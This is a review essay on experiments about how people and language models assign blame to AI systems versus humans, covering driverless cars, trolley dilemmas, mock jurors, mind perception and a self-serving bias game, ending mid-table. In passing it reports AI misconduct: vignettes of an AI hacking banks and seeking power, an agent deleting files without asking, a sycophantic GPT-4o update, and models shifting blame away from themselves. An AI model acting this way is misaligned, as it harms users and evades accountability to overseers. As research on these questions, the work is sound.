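Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, studied deliberate choices instead of accidents. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. On average, the 195 students who judged this case blamed an AI program more (44 out of 100) than a railway worker (32). Whether the agent diverted the trolley made no difference. The students also rated the AI's behaviour as less moral than the worker's, but no more wrong.

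In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push another person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Another 194 students strongly disapproved of pushing, and their ratings of how moral and how wrong it was did not reliably differ by whether a person or an AI did the pushing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people reason deliberately about the trolley dilemma but react emotionally to the push.

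In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) found a difference in the opposite direction. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Participants thought this was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a person or an AI system that made its own decisions, but they held the human pilot more morally responsible. The difference in responsibility was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany.

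Some of that responsibility seems to have moved to the general. People held him 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot. The average responsibility they assigned to the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions.

Philosophers have long worried about a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody can justly answer because the people involved did not control the machine and the machine cannot deserve blame. Sparrow, who helped develop this argument, expected people to be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen's participants were mostly willing to do so, and in the United States and Germany their average rating of the AI pilot was above the middle of the scale. The philosophical argument may still be right, since it concerns whom people *should* hold responsible.

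Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference in how participants blamed people and machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories in which a person and a machine act independently. Participants blamed a party that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and the size of this effect did not depend on which party was the machine. In the third study, more blame for one party also meant less for the other.

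The stories covered driving, medicine and military decisions, so subject matter alone cannot explain why other researchers found a difference between judgments of people and machines. A clear account of who broke a norm may leave readers less room for assumptions about machines, although Kneer and Christen still found a difference when their story described an equally clear war crime.

### Swapping the roles

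A machine and a person in the same story usually do different things, so it is easy to mistake a reaction to the act for a reaction to the machine. Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, for example, reports average blame of 78 out of 100 for the AI and 45 for the user in the story of the user who asks an AI system for money. But the AI had decided to hack bank accounts, and the user had asked for nothing illegal.

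Carro and Lagnado therefore wrote versions in which the AI gives the instruction and the person does the hacking. The table compares average blame for a person and an AI in the same role.

| Role | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Only asks the other to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked for money and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

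In every role, people blamed the person 20 to 40 points more than the AI. The original result, in which the AI received more blame than its user, comes from comparing an AI that chose a crime (74) with a person who did not (50).

The two columns come from separately recruited samples, with average ages of about 38 and 45, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. Some of the swapped stories are also odd. For example, if a computer tells someone to make money and that person then robs a bank, a reader may think the computer's instruction hardly matters.

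These results still conflict with the driving studies, which also kept the role the same but found more blame for the machine. This may be because the hacking was deliberate and the crashes were not. When a crime is deliberate, people may doubt that a machine fully meant it. Blame for an accident depends mostly on who could have prevented it, and people may expect more of a machine that never gets tired or distracted. The war crime fits this explanation, but the trolley dilemma doesn't, because the AI there made a deliberate choice and people blamed it more.

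#### How much the machine decides

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the first version, the user tells it to hack the banks. In the second, the user asks for money and the AI chooses the method. In the third, the AI also sets the goal, because it has concluded that money would give it more influence over society.

Average blame for the AI rose from 47 in the first version to 74 in the second and 73 in the third. Blame for the user fell from 87 to 50 and then 49, which is easy to explain because only the first user ordered a crime. The AI's rise is better evidence that autonomy matters, because the AI hacked the banks in both of the first two versions. Once the AI had chosen the crime, also choosing the goal made no detectable difference, even though an AI that seeks power for itself sounds more alarming.

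Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI under instructions has little freedom to refuse. A person given the same order can say no, so carrying it out suggests that they share the intention behind it. This would explain why the human hacker who followed orders got 87 and the AI hacker got 47.

### Whether people see a mind in the machine

Autonomy in these stories concerns what a machine decides, but people may also differ in how much of a mind they see in it. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a dinner plate to an adult human. Each participant rated half of them on scales from 0 to 100.

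For agency, here meaning planning and self-control, the AI systems averaged from 22 for a robot puppy called Jennie to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. An adult human averaged 94. For experience, meaning pain and pleasure, the AI systems averaged only 5 to 17, and ChatGPT's score did not reliably differ from a rock's.

Ratings of moral agency were higher and more varied. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving averaged 55, close to a chimpanzee. A Roomba vacuum cleaner averaged 23, and an adult human 94. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. All the AI systems scored well below a corporation.

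The ranking also differed from the one for mental agency. Cicero came first in planning and self-control but relatively low in moral agency, perhaps because a game player has little opportunity to hurt anyone. The measure may have raised the car's score. Ladak and colleagues averaged answers to two questions: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Someone can think it would be terrible for a car to hit a pedestrian without thinking the car deserves to be held responsible.

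Studies differ widely on how much mind people see in AI. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites both a comparison of AI to a rock and evidence that a majority of people may see real mental states, or even consciousness, in AI.

#### Giving the machine a hobby

In Ladak and colleagues' study, people attributed more moral agency to the AI systems they saw as having more agency or experience. This correlation cannot show that seeing a mind causes blame, so Joo tried to change how much mind people saw. One experiment used two stories, one about an AI system that favours high-status people when deciding which medical workers get vaccinated first, and one about an AI system that hides important news from the public. Half the participants read about a plain AI program. The other half read about an AI with a name, an age, a height, hobbies and a dog, which likes coffee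 and *Star Wars*.

The description raised the AI's average fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale. It did not lower the ratings for anyone else. The averages for the programmer and the company rose slightly, to 6.13 and 6.04, although these changes could be due to chance.

In the next experiment, 101 people divided up the responsibility for an AI showing violent videos to small children. Calling the AI Tony, and describing it as a guitar player that could make intentional decisions, raised its share from 5.8 to 10.2 per cent. The company's share fell from 29.5 to 23.2 per cent.

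Joo's results show fairly consistently that a humanlike description increases blame for the machine. The evidence that it reduces blame for the company is much weaker. The company's share fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and that result reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045) only because the test was one-sided. Even Tony received less than half as much blame as the company.

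### The people behind the machine

An AI system always has a developer, whereas the driver of an ordinary car can be the only person involved in a crash. Carro and Lagnado tested what happens when the story mentions the developer. In one version, the company learns from its own safety tests that the AI can attack banks, but releases it anyway. In the other, the company never runs the tests.

Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft in both versions, and judged it about as harshly for ignoring tests as for skipping them. Adding a developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly when the user had asked only for money, although this user had also left the system unsupervised. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so the drop cannot be explained by their having to divide a fixed total among the parties.

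Describing the machine in more detail had a similar effect. Average blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28 when the story split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. The tool received more blame than the language model (79 versus 70). So a company might change how people judge its customers just by describing its product as several interacting parts.

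People also disagree about responsibility when nobody has committed a crime. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports participants' views on dark patterns, designs that push users toward choices they might not otherwise make. For a chatbot whose reasoning users could not see, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some thought the company was trying to deflect blame by warning about possible errors.

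### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

Under American accident law, an AI system is not a legal person. It cannot be at fault or pay damages, so a jury that blames it has to assign the fault to another party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, tested which party jurors would blame instead. In the experiment, 199 Americans each acted as a juror in two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and some lost business data.

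Jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that provides it). Among the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors did so more often in the cases about the manuscript and the lost data (about 40 and 37 per cent of answers) than in those about the kidnapping and the weight-loss plan (16 and 10 per cent). Some jurors blamed the AI in the manuscript and data cases even though the deployer had also helped cause the harm.

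The jurors' explanations show that people see the machine's relation to the company differently. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted files "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could only delete what the deployer's settings allowed.

Jurors then learned that the AI could not be at fault, and divided the 100 per cent again among the other three. Whether the new division counts as a shift of blame depends on how one would expect jurors to divide it. The table shows a case in which a juror had given the AI 15 per cent.

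| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Deployer takes over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second answer, first juror | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The proportional shares come from this formula:

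new share = 100 × old share / (100 − AI's share)

Scaling the victim's share up in proportion gives 100 × 10 / 85, or 11.8. All three jurors started from the same division. The first moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, and the second scaled up all the remaining shares in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's.

If the deployer should answer for everything its product does, both the second and the third juror let some blame fall on the wrong people. By this standard, the same happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). By the proportional standard, only the third juror misplaced blame, and this happened in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

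The higher figure depends on a view about who ought to pay. Nguyen and colleagues support that view by comparing the AI to an employee, whose faults the law usually charges to the employer, but they do not fully commit to it. The lower figure better measures whether jurors changed their minds about the people involved, though it may still be a little too high. It excludes changes of up to one point, or a tenth of the AI's original share if that is larger, but people who divide 100 points twice can easily vary by more than that for no particular reason.

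Leakage matters in practice even at 27 per cent. Under a rule that reduces damages by the victim's own share of fault, the victim in the third juror's case would recover 75 per cent of the damages, when they might have recovered 90 per cent.

In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned how their fault percentages would translate into money. Some rules have a cutoff, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear half the fault or more. Jurors rarely moved a party across a cutoff, and those who did attributed the change to something other than the rule or the money.

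The study also weakens the case that people blame an AI because they think it has a mind. Jurors rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they use in daily life, but these ratings correlated only weakly with how much they faulted the AI (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience), and both correlations could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Joo's experiments, because a juror's opinion of ChatGPT may have little to do with their opinion of a fictional system that deletes files. But it suggests that many people blame an AI without believing that it has much of a mind.

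### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on driverless cars

Researchers have studied this question far less in language models. In the most direct test, Chu and colleagues gave the driving stories to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for both ratings and reasons. Their data are from 2023, so the findings describe models that are several generations old.

#### Two published experiments

The first study repeated Liu and Du's experiment in Chinese, with about 90 chats for each version of the crash. GPT-4 gave the machine side an average blame of 9.01 out of 10 and the human driver 8.30. It also rated the machine side as more of a cause of the death (9.73 against 9.32). GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference on either question.

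The second study used four of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories in English. In two, a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the car, and in the other two a tree falls. The models answered on scales from 0 to 1. The table compares their ratings of the driverless car with their ratings of the human driver.

| Judgement | People (earlier study) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | higher | +0.08 | +0.07 |
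| Morally right | lower | −0.08 | no reliable difference |
| Intentional | higher | −0.08 | no reliable difference |
| Responsible | higher | lower in two stories | −0.07 |

Like people, GPT-4 rated the car's act as worse than the human driver's, but its ratings of intention were the opposite of people's. It also rated the car as less responsible than the human driver in both stories about a falling tree. The models' explanations usually described driverless cars as following programmed algorithms and having no intentions or consciousness. Some also assigned part of the responsibility to developers and operators.

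Hidalgo and colleagues suggested that people judge machines more harshly because they see machines' actions as more intentional. That cannot explain GPT-4's harsher ratings, because GPT-4 rated the same actions as less intentional. This is good evidence that models can reach verdicts similar to people's on different grounds. GPT-4's explanations may not show what produced its ratings, but the ratings alone conflict with the human pattern.

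#### A new story

Because the models could have learned about both published experiments from their training text, Chu and colleagues wrote a new story for the third study. On a cold and windy day, a car suddenly changes lanes. In one version, a driver for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In the other, a fully automated vehicle does the same. In November 2023, 259 people in China judged one version or the other, and each model judged each version in 117 chats.

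People and both models blamed the machine side more. They also saw it as more of a cause, by 0.74 points for people, 1.44 for GPT-4 and 0.72 for GPT-3.5. The models answered before the human answers could have been published, so they cannot simply have copied them. They might still have picked up a general suspicion of driverless cars from news reports and online arguments, as the view that models absorb human patterns would predict.

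Liu and Du proposed that machine-caused crashes provoke stronger negative feelings, which then increase blame. In this study, people felt about equally negative whether the machine (7.38) or the driver (7.43) caused the crash, yet they blamed the machine more. GPT-4 reported more negative feelings about the machine's crash (8.50) than the driver's (8.11), but Chu and colleagues doubt that it has feelings that could affect its judgement. GPT-3.5 mostly refused to answer the question about feelings.

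#### Comparing the gaps

The third study illustrates why effect sizes from people and models are hard to compare. The next table gives the blame ratings on the ten-point scale. The spread combines the standard deviations for the two versions:

spread = √((SD for the machine² + SD for the driver²) / 2)

| Respondent | Machine side | Human driver | Gap in points | Spread | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
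| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 2.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 1.31 |

GPT-4's gap of 2.92 points is about twice the human gap of 1.49, but its d (the gap divided by the spread of the answers) is about five times as large because its answers varied much less. For people, the standard deviations were 2.65 and 2.40, which gives a spread of 2.53 and a d of 0.59. For GPT-4, they were 0.99 and 0.91, which gives a spread of 0.95 and a d slightly above 3. With the human spread, GPT-4's gap would give a d of only 1.15.

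GPT-3.5's d is more than twice that of people, which suggests a stronger bias against machines, but its gap in points is smaller than theirs, which suggests a weaker one. The gap in points matters more to someone who asks a chatbot about a crash, because it measures how much the answer would change if a machine had been driving.

GPT-4's gap was larger than people's because it put less blame on the human driver who swerved to avoid another car. Its average blame rating for the driver was 3.80, compared with 5.24 among people. Its average for the machine side was almost the same as theirs, at 6.72 compared with 6.73.

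### The manufacturer in the question

The blame questions in the first and third studies have a serious problem. Chu and colleagues asked how much to blame the driver when a person caused the crash, but asked about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together when the machine caused it. A respondent who thinks that software can't deserve blame could still give a high rating because the manufacturer sold a car that loses control in the wind, and the gap would then reflect a judgement about the company.

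The same wording appeared in Liu and Du's original experiment, so it affects the human results too. It affects the third study's comparison between people and models less, because both answered the same question. But it makes the gap a poor measure of how people or models judge a *machine*.

The second study asked about the car alone, and the models tended to hold it less responsible than the human driver. Chu and colleagues consider the change in wording a likely reason. But the second study also used different stories and asked about responsibility in general instead of blame or cause, so these differences could also have affected the result. Americans in the original version of that study held the car more responsible even though the question didn't mention a manufacturer, so wording can't fully explain people's judgments.

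A fairer test would include a separate rating for every party. In the supermarket story, those parties are the automated vehicle, its manufacturer and the supermarket in one version, and the driver and the supermarket in the other. The supermarket also employed the human driver, but nobody asked whether it should have kept its vans off the road in that weather.

Until someone runs such a test, the sceptics have a reasonable objection to these ratings. They predicted that a model's answer would depend on how the question describes the machine, and that appears to have happened, although the experiments were not designed to test it.

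It is also unclear whether judging machines more harshly is a mistake. Chu and colleagues call it a bias but allow that people may have good reasons, such as caution about a new technology or a wish to push companies to improve it. It can also be reasonable to expect more of an advanced system than of a driver with human reflexes. These reasons best support judging the manufacturer harshly, since it can act on criticism, and are weaker grounds for excusing a human driver.

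### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. Chu and colleagues warn that more powerful models may give more biased moral advice, because GPT-4 showed the human pattern more consistently than GPT-3.5. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and both answered without the reasoning modes that later models have. A newer model might detect that the manufacturer appears in only one version of the question, or it might have been trained on more text about driverless cars.

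Some recent evidence addresses the related question of how much mind models attribute to machines. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, gave three models a questionnaire about how far various things have humanlike mental states, and compared their answers with those of 500 people. An earlier paper by the same team, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), describes the method in more detail. The questionnaire had 18 items, each rated from 0 to 10, and each model answered every item 100 times.

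| Rated entity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, such as a cheetah | 6.25 | 4.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 |
| Technology, such as a robot | 1.86 | 1.88 |

The models' averages for chatbots and other technology were very close to people's. The large difference was for animals, to which the models attributed much less mind than people did.

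The models' ratings for machines closely match people's, but the models may not have learned them from people. Kim and colleagues also removed an internal direction that leads the models to refuse harmful requests. The average rating for chatbots then rose from 2.41 to 4.39, well above the human average. This suggests that safety training had held the rating down, and that it ended up near the human average by coincidence. The study is from 2026, but it used small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are older and much weaker than current assistants.

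It is unknown whether a language model's judgements of blame are connected to its judgements of how much of a mind a machine has, because Kim and colleagues did not ask their models to blame anyone and Chu and colleagues did not ask theirs how much of a mind a driverless car has. A simple test, based on Joo's experiments, would be to give a current model the story about violent videos twice, once with an unnamed algorithm and once with Tony the guitar player, and see whether the blame changes.

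## How models judge their own responsibility

People often take more credit for their successes than blame for their failures, which psychologists call a self-serving bias. A model trained on human writing could have learned this bias too. Banaji found that models condemned others for reasoning they had used themselves, which suggests that they did learn it. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* also found that models tend to rate an action as less risky when it is presented as their own.

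Neither finding concerns credit or blame for an outcome the model helped cause. To study that, researchers need to have a model and a partner act together in a task whose outcome affects them both, then ask each how much of that outcome was their own doing.

### A game with a predator

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B such a task, a game that 764 people had played in an earlier experiment. A player chooses one of nine locations in a line that leads towards a predator. Location L is worth L² points, so location 3 is worth 9 and location 7 is worth 49. The predator attacks more often at higher locations, and an attack takes away 10 points. Players know the rewards but have to learn the risks by playing.

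Each player first plays 120 rounds alone and then 60 rounds with a partner. A round with a partner goes like this:

1. Each player predicts where the partner will go.
2. Both players choose a location in private.
3. The game puts them both at the midpoint of their choices. If one chooses 3 and the other 6, they both end up at 5 (the midpoint, rounded up).
4. Both earn the reward at that location, or both lose 10 points to the predator.
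5. Each player sees the partner's choice and says how much of the credit for the reward, or the blame for the attack, they deserve themselves.

The possible answers to the last question are 0 ("completely my partner"), 0.25, 0.5 ("equally both of us"), 0.75 and 1 ("completely me"). According to the instructions, the partner will never see the answer, so there is little reason to be polite.

Copies of one model play similarly, so Okada and colleagues gave each copy a sentence or two about its attitude to risk. The boldest description said that risk-taking is generally worthwhile. They dropped two of the most cautious descriptions because every copy given either one stayed at location 1 for the whole game. The final experiment had 800 model players in 400 pairs.

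Each answer came from a separate request containing the instructions and a table of all earlier rounds. The model's "own" choices were therefore the ones the table assigned to "you". The prompts did not ask the model to answer as an AI system, so the study tests whether a model favours the player whose role it has, not whether it accepts responsibility as a machine.

### Credit for rewards and blame for attacks

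On average, people's share of the credit after a reward was 0.081 higher than their share of the blame after an attack. The gap for the models was 0.031. The standardised effects are close (0.48 for people and 0.43 for the models) only because the models varied less.

The averages don't show that the bias differs among players. The table gives the share that players assigned to themselves, split by whether they had chosen a safer or riskier location than their partner.

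| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Models: credit | Models: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than partner's | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Same as partner's | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Riskier than partner's | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Safer + riskier | 1.13 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Among people, the bias came mostly from the cautious partner, who took nearly half the credit for a reward but less than a third of the blame for an attack. Among the models, it came from the bold partner.

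The bottom row adds the first and third rows, and it is a rough check on whether players judge themselves as they judge their partners. If both partners apply one standard to the same round, their shares should add up to 1. People claimed about 113 per cent of the credit between them and accepted 92 per cent of the blame. The models also claimed too much credit, but their shares of the blame added up almost exactly. (The totals are approximate, because they combine averages over many players.)

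However, a pair that always answered 0.5 would pass this check perfectly, and the models came fairly close to doing that. They chose 0.5 in 74 per cent of rounds and never chose 1. The average model player used 2.2 of the five possible answers in 60 rounds, while the average person used 4.0.

### Fairness or avoidance

An even split is often the right answer. When both players choose the same location, they contribute equally, and the models' average in those rounds was 0.50 for both credit and blame. Many pairs also played similarly. When they played alone, two players with the bold description differed by 0.82 locations on average, compared with 4.00 for a bold player and a cautious one.

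The models did not ignore the facts either. Okada and colleagues estimated how much a player's share rose for each step by which the player's choice was riskier than the partner's:

own share = baseline + slope × (own location − partner's location)

| | Slope after a reward | Slope after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| Models | 0.049 | 0.036 |

After a reward, the models responded to the difference in choices slightly more than people did, but after an attack they responded about half as much. A person who had gone four steps further than their partner accepted about 0.26 more of the blame than a person who had made the same choice as their partner. For models, the difference was about 0.14.

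A fair judge would do the opposite. Who deserves credit for a reward is debatable, because the bold partner made it bigger and the cautious one made an attack less likely. The bold partner is the obvious one to blame for an attack, having pulled both players closer to the predator. Bold models claimed about two thirds of the credit for rewards, although rewards depend partly on luck, as attacks do. This weakens the argument that the players should share blame equally, whatever they chose, because attacks are partly bad luck and both players accepted the midpoint rule.

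The averages give a rough idea of how often bold models chose something other than an even split. If nearly all their other answers were 0.75, they claimed most of the credit in about 62 per cent of rewarded rounds but accepted most of the blame in only about 27 per cent of attacks. So they chose the even split more often when the alternative was to accept most of the blame. That looks more like avoiding blame than being fair, though only for the bold models. The cautious models could have put more of the blame on their partners, as people did, but they mostly didn't.

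The model may also have been repeating its previous answers about credit and blame, which were included in the table of earlier rounds. A model that had answered 0.5 ten times in a row may have written 0.5 again because it was continuing the pattern. Okada and colleagues could test this by removing those answers from the table. A scale without a midpoint, or one with a separate "can't say" option, would help to distinguish a judgement of equal blame from a refusal to judge.

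The most direct test of a double standard would have the models judge two strangers who made the same choices, but the study has no such condition. The results resemble those from the box-lifting game, in which models judged other people and also gave ratings closer to human ratings for successes than for failures. This suggests that part of the pattern does not depend on models judging themselves. The result also comes from one model, released in 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

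#### Whether the ratings go with behaviour

Okada and colleagues also asked whether players who were generous in their ratings were more accommodating in their choices. They fitted a formula to each player's choices, in which w is the weight the player gives to the partner's preferences. For positive w:

value of a location = w × (how close it is to the partner's predicted choice) + (1 − w) × (how much the player likes it)

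The average w was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the models. In both groups, partners moved towards each other. The bold partner moved further among people, and the cautious partner moved further among the models. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the models showed no detectable adjustment.

People with a higher w had a weaker self-serving bias (a correlation of −0.25). For the models the correlation was −0.15, but this weakened to −0.04, which could easily be chance, when the analysis adjusted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements of responsibility are largely disconnected from how they compromise. The evidence that models differ from people in this way is weaker than that conclusion implies, because the human correlation also weakened, to −0.13, and the gap between −0.13 and −0.04 was not statistically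 significant. Only a third analysis, which included both partners' weights, found a reliable difference between people and models.

### What developers tell models about themselves

A model in the predator game can rely only on its role. An assistant's answer about its own conduct may also reflect how its developer trained it to describe itself. Two large developers publish documents describing how their models should behave.

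Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's current approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026. They write that the document plays a crucial role in training and that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. They list "several Claude models" among the authors, which is unusual credit for a system whose responsibility is in dispute.

*The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the document as setting up a hierarchy with Anthropic at the top, then the businesses that build products on Claude, and then the people who use them. Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes have the final say. Such a hierarchy determines whose instructions take priority, but not who is to blame. If a hospital tells a dosing system to skip a safety check, the system may be right to give the hospital's instructions priority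 over a nurse's, but that doesn't determine how much blame each of them deserves for an overdose.

The constitution also discusses consciousness and moral rights. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic considers these questions necessary and expects its views on them to change. These questions mostly concern whether Claude is a moral patient, so even a confident answer would not show that it is a moral agent.

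The form of the document matters more for agency. Shany and colleagues observe, in an article summarised in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the constitution relies mostly on broad standards instead of clear-cut rules. Standards leave more for the model to decide than rules do. People in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed an AI system more for a crime it had chosen itself, so developers who ask a model to use its judgement may increase the blame people place on it.

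OpenAI made a similar change of emphasis when it revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. The model should consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and be truthful about what it does. The revision also changed the guidance on side effects and replaced "the assistant" with "GPT" throughout, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

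Some of this dates back to principles for agents that OpenAI added in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the model to a consultant who may do only what the client has agreed to. The model should also prefer reversible actions and tell the user about any irreversible ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

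In the path model of blame, observers also consider foreseeability and prevention when a harm was unintended. But the Spec uses them to guide the model before it acts, whereas people assign blame for what an agent has already done. The comparison with a consultant is also limited, because a client can sue a consultant who exceeds the contract but cannot sue GPT.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that responsibility for a model's action has to be traced through everyone behind it, including the many people who shaped the model's judgement. By this standard, even European law is incomplete, because it covers the provider, the company that uses the system and the person who oversees it, but not this last group. A document addressed to a model can describe the model's part well and still be a poor guide to dividing blame.

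Models also do not always behave as their developers' published specifications intend. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic although OpenAI's specification prohibited sycophancy.

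### What models say when an AI causes harm

Nobody could have predicted GPT-4's blame ratings in the driverless car studies from its explanations alone. The explanations usually described the cars as having no intentions, yet in two of the three studies GPT-4 blamed the machine side more than a human driver. The explanations and ratings may still be consistent, because the machine side included the manufacturer.

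*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) treats the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system as separate parties, which participants rank from most to least responsible. The format was designed for people but would also suit models. In one scenario, a student copies a wrong answer to a maths problem. In another, someone deliberately uses an AI system to run a disinformation campaign. In a third, a person asks for advice during a public health emergency, receives false guidelines and shares them online. The user's fault differs greatly between these cases, so a model that gave the same ranking every time would probably be repeating a general position instead of judging each case.

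### Why "I am not a moral agent" is weak evidence

If an assistant answers a question about its own responsibility with "I am not a moral agent", that answer is a poor guide to how the model would divide the blame for an overdose or a crash. The answer may well be true, as Keshet's argument implies, but that doesn't make it good evidence of how the model assigns blame.

The first reason is that training can produce the sentence directly. How much a statement should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let H be the hypothesis that the model assigns little responsibility to AI systems in concrete cases:

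odds of H after the statement = odds before × P(statement if H is true) / P(statement if H is false)

If a developer has trained the model so thoroughly that it makes the statement 95 per cent of the time whether or not the statement is true, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the statement provides no evidence. If the model makes the statement 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false, the ratio is about 1.19, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

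This worry is realistic. When Kim and colleagues removed models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, that change alone raised the models' ratings of chatbots' minds. So safety training meant for another purpose can affect what a model writes about systems like itself.

A model's denial that it is a moral agent leaves most questions about responsibility open. The model can, without contradicting itself, rate an AI system as the main cause of a harm, since things that aren't moral agents, such as a falling tree, can also be the main cause. It could also hold that the system failed at its task and that the company should pay. The denial therefore doesn't show that the model thinks the AI bears no responsibility for causing the harm or failing at its task.

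An assistant's apology is weak evidence of how it judges its own responsibility. An assistant that deletes a user's files and writes "I take full responsibility" may be repeating a phrase common in companies' letters to customers. It might still assign most of the blame to the user if someone described the same incident in a new conversation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mentions a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Researchers could use this incident to test whether a model judges itself by the same standard as others. They could write three versions, in which the assistant is a human, another company's model or the model being tested, and ask the model to rate separately the responsibility of the user, the assistant and, where there is one, the developer. A model with a single standard should give itself about the same rating as the other company's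 model. Researchers could repeat the test after the model has actually deleted some files in a simulated computer, so that it is judging its own mistake instead of a story.

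## Whether a judgement of responsibility changes who bears the cost

People who hold someone responsible for a problem often think that person should bear its cost. They expect a careless driver to pay for the repairs, and in Weiner's theory they are less willing to help someone who could have avoided the trouble. A language model might agree with people about who is responsible without concluding that the responsible person should bear the cost. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tests this with medical cases in which two patients need a treatment that only one can have.

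The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Seven models answered both with and without a reasoning mode and five in only one mode, giving 19 configurations. Each configuration responded to every version of the stories in ten separate sessions. Most of these models are far newer than the ones that judged driverless cars.

### From the habit to the lost kidney

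Patients A and B both need a kidney transplant, but only one kidney is available. Whoever doesn't receive it stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, any of which can damage the kidneys. After the diagnosis, B either quits or continues. A receives the kidney because of B's habit.

The models then answered three questions about B on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The human averages come from an earlier study, in which 188 people answered the same questions.

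| Is B responsible for … | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | 3.76 |
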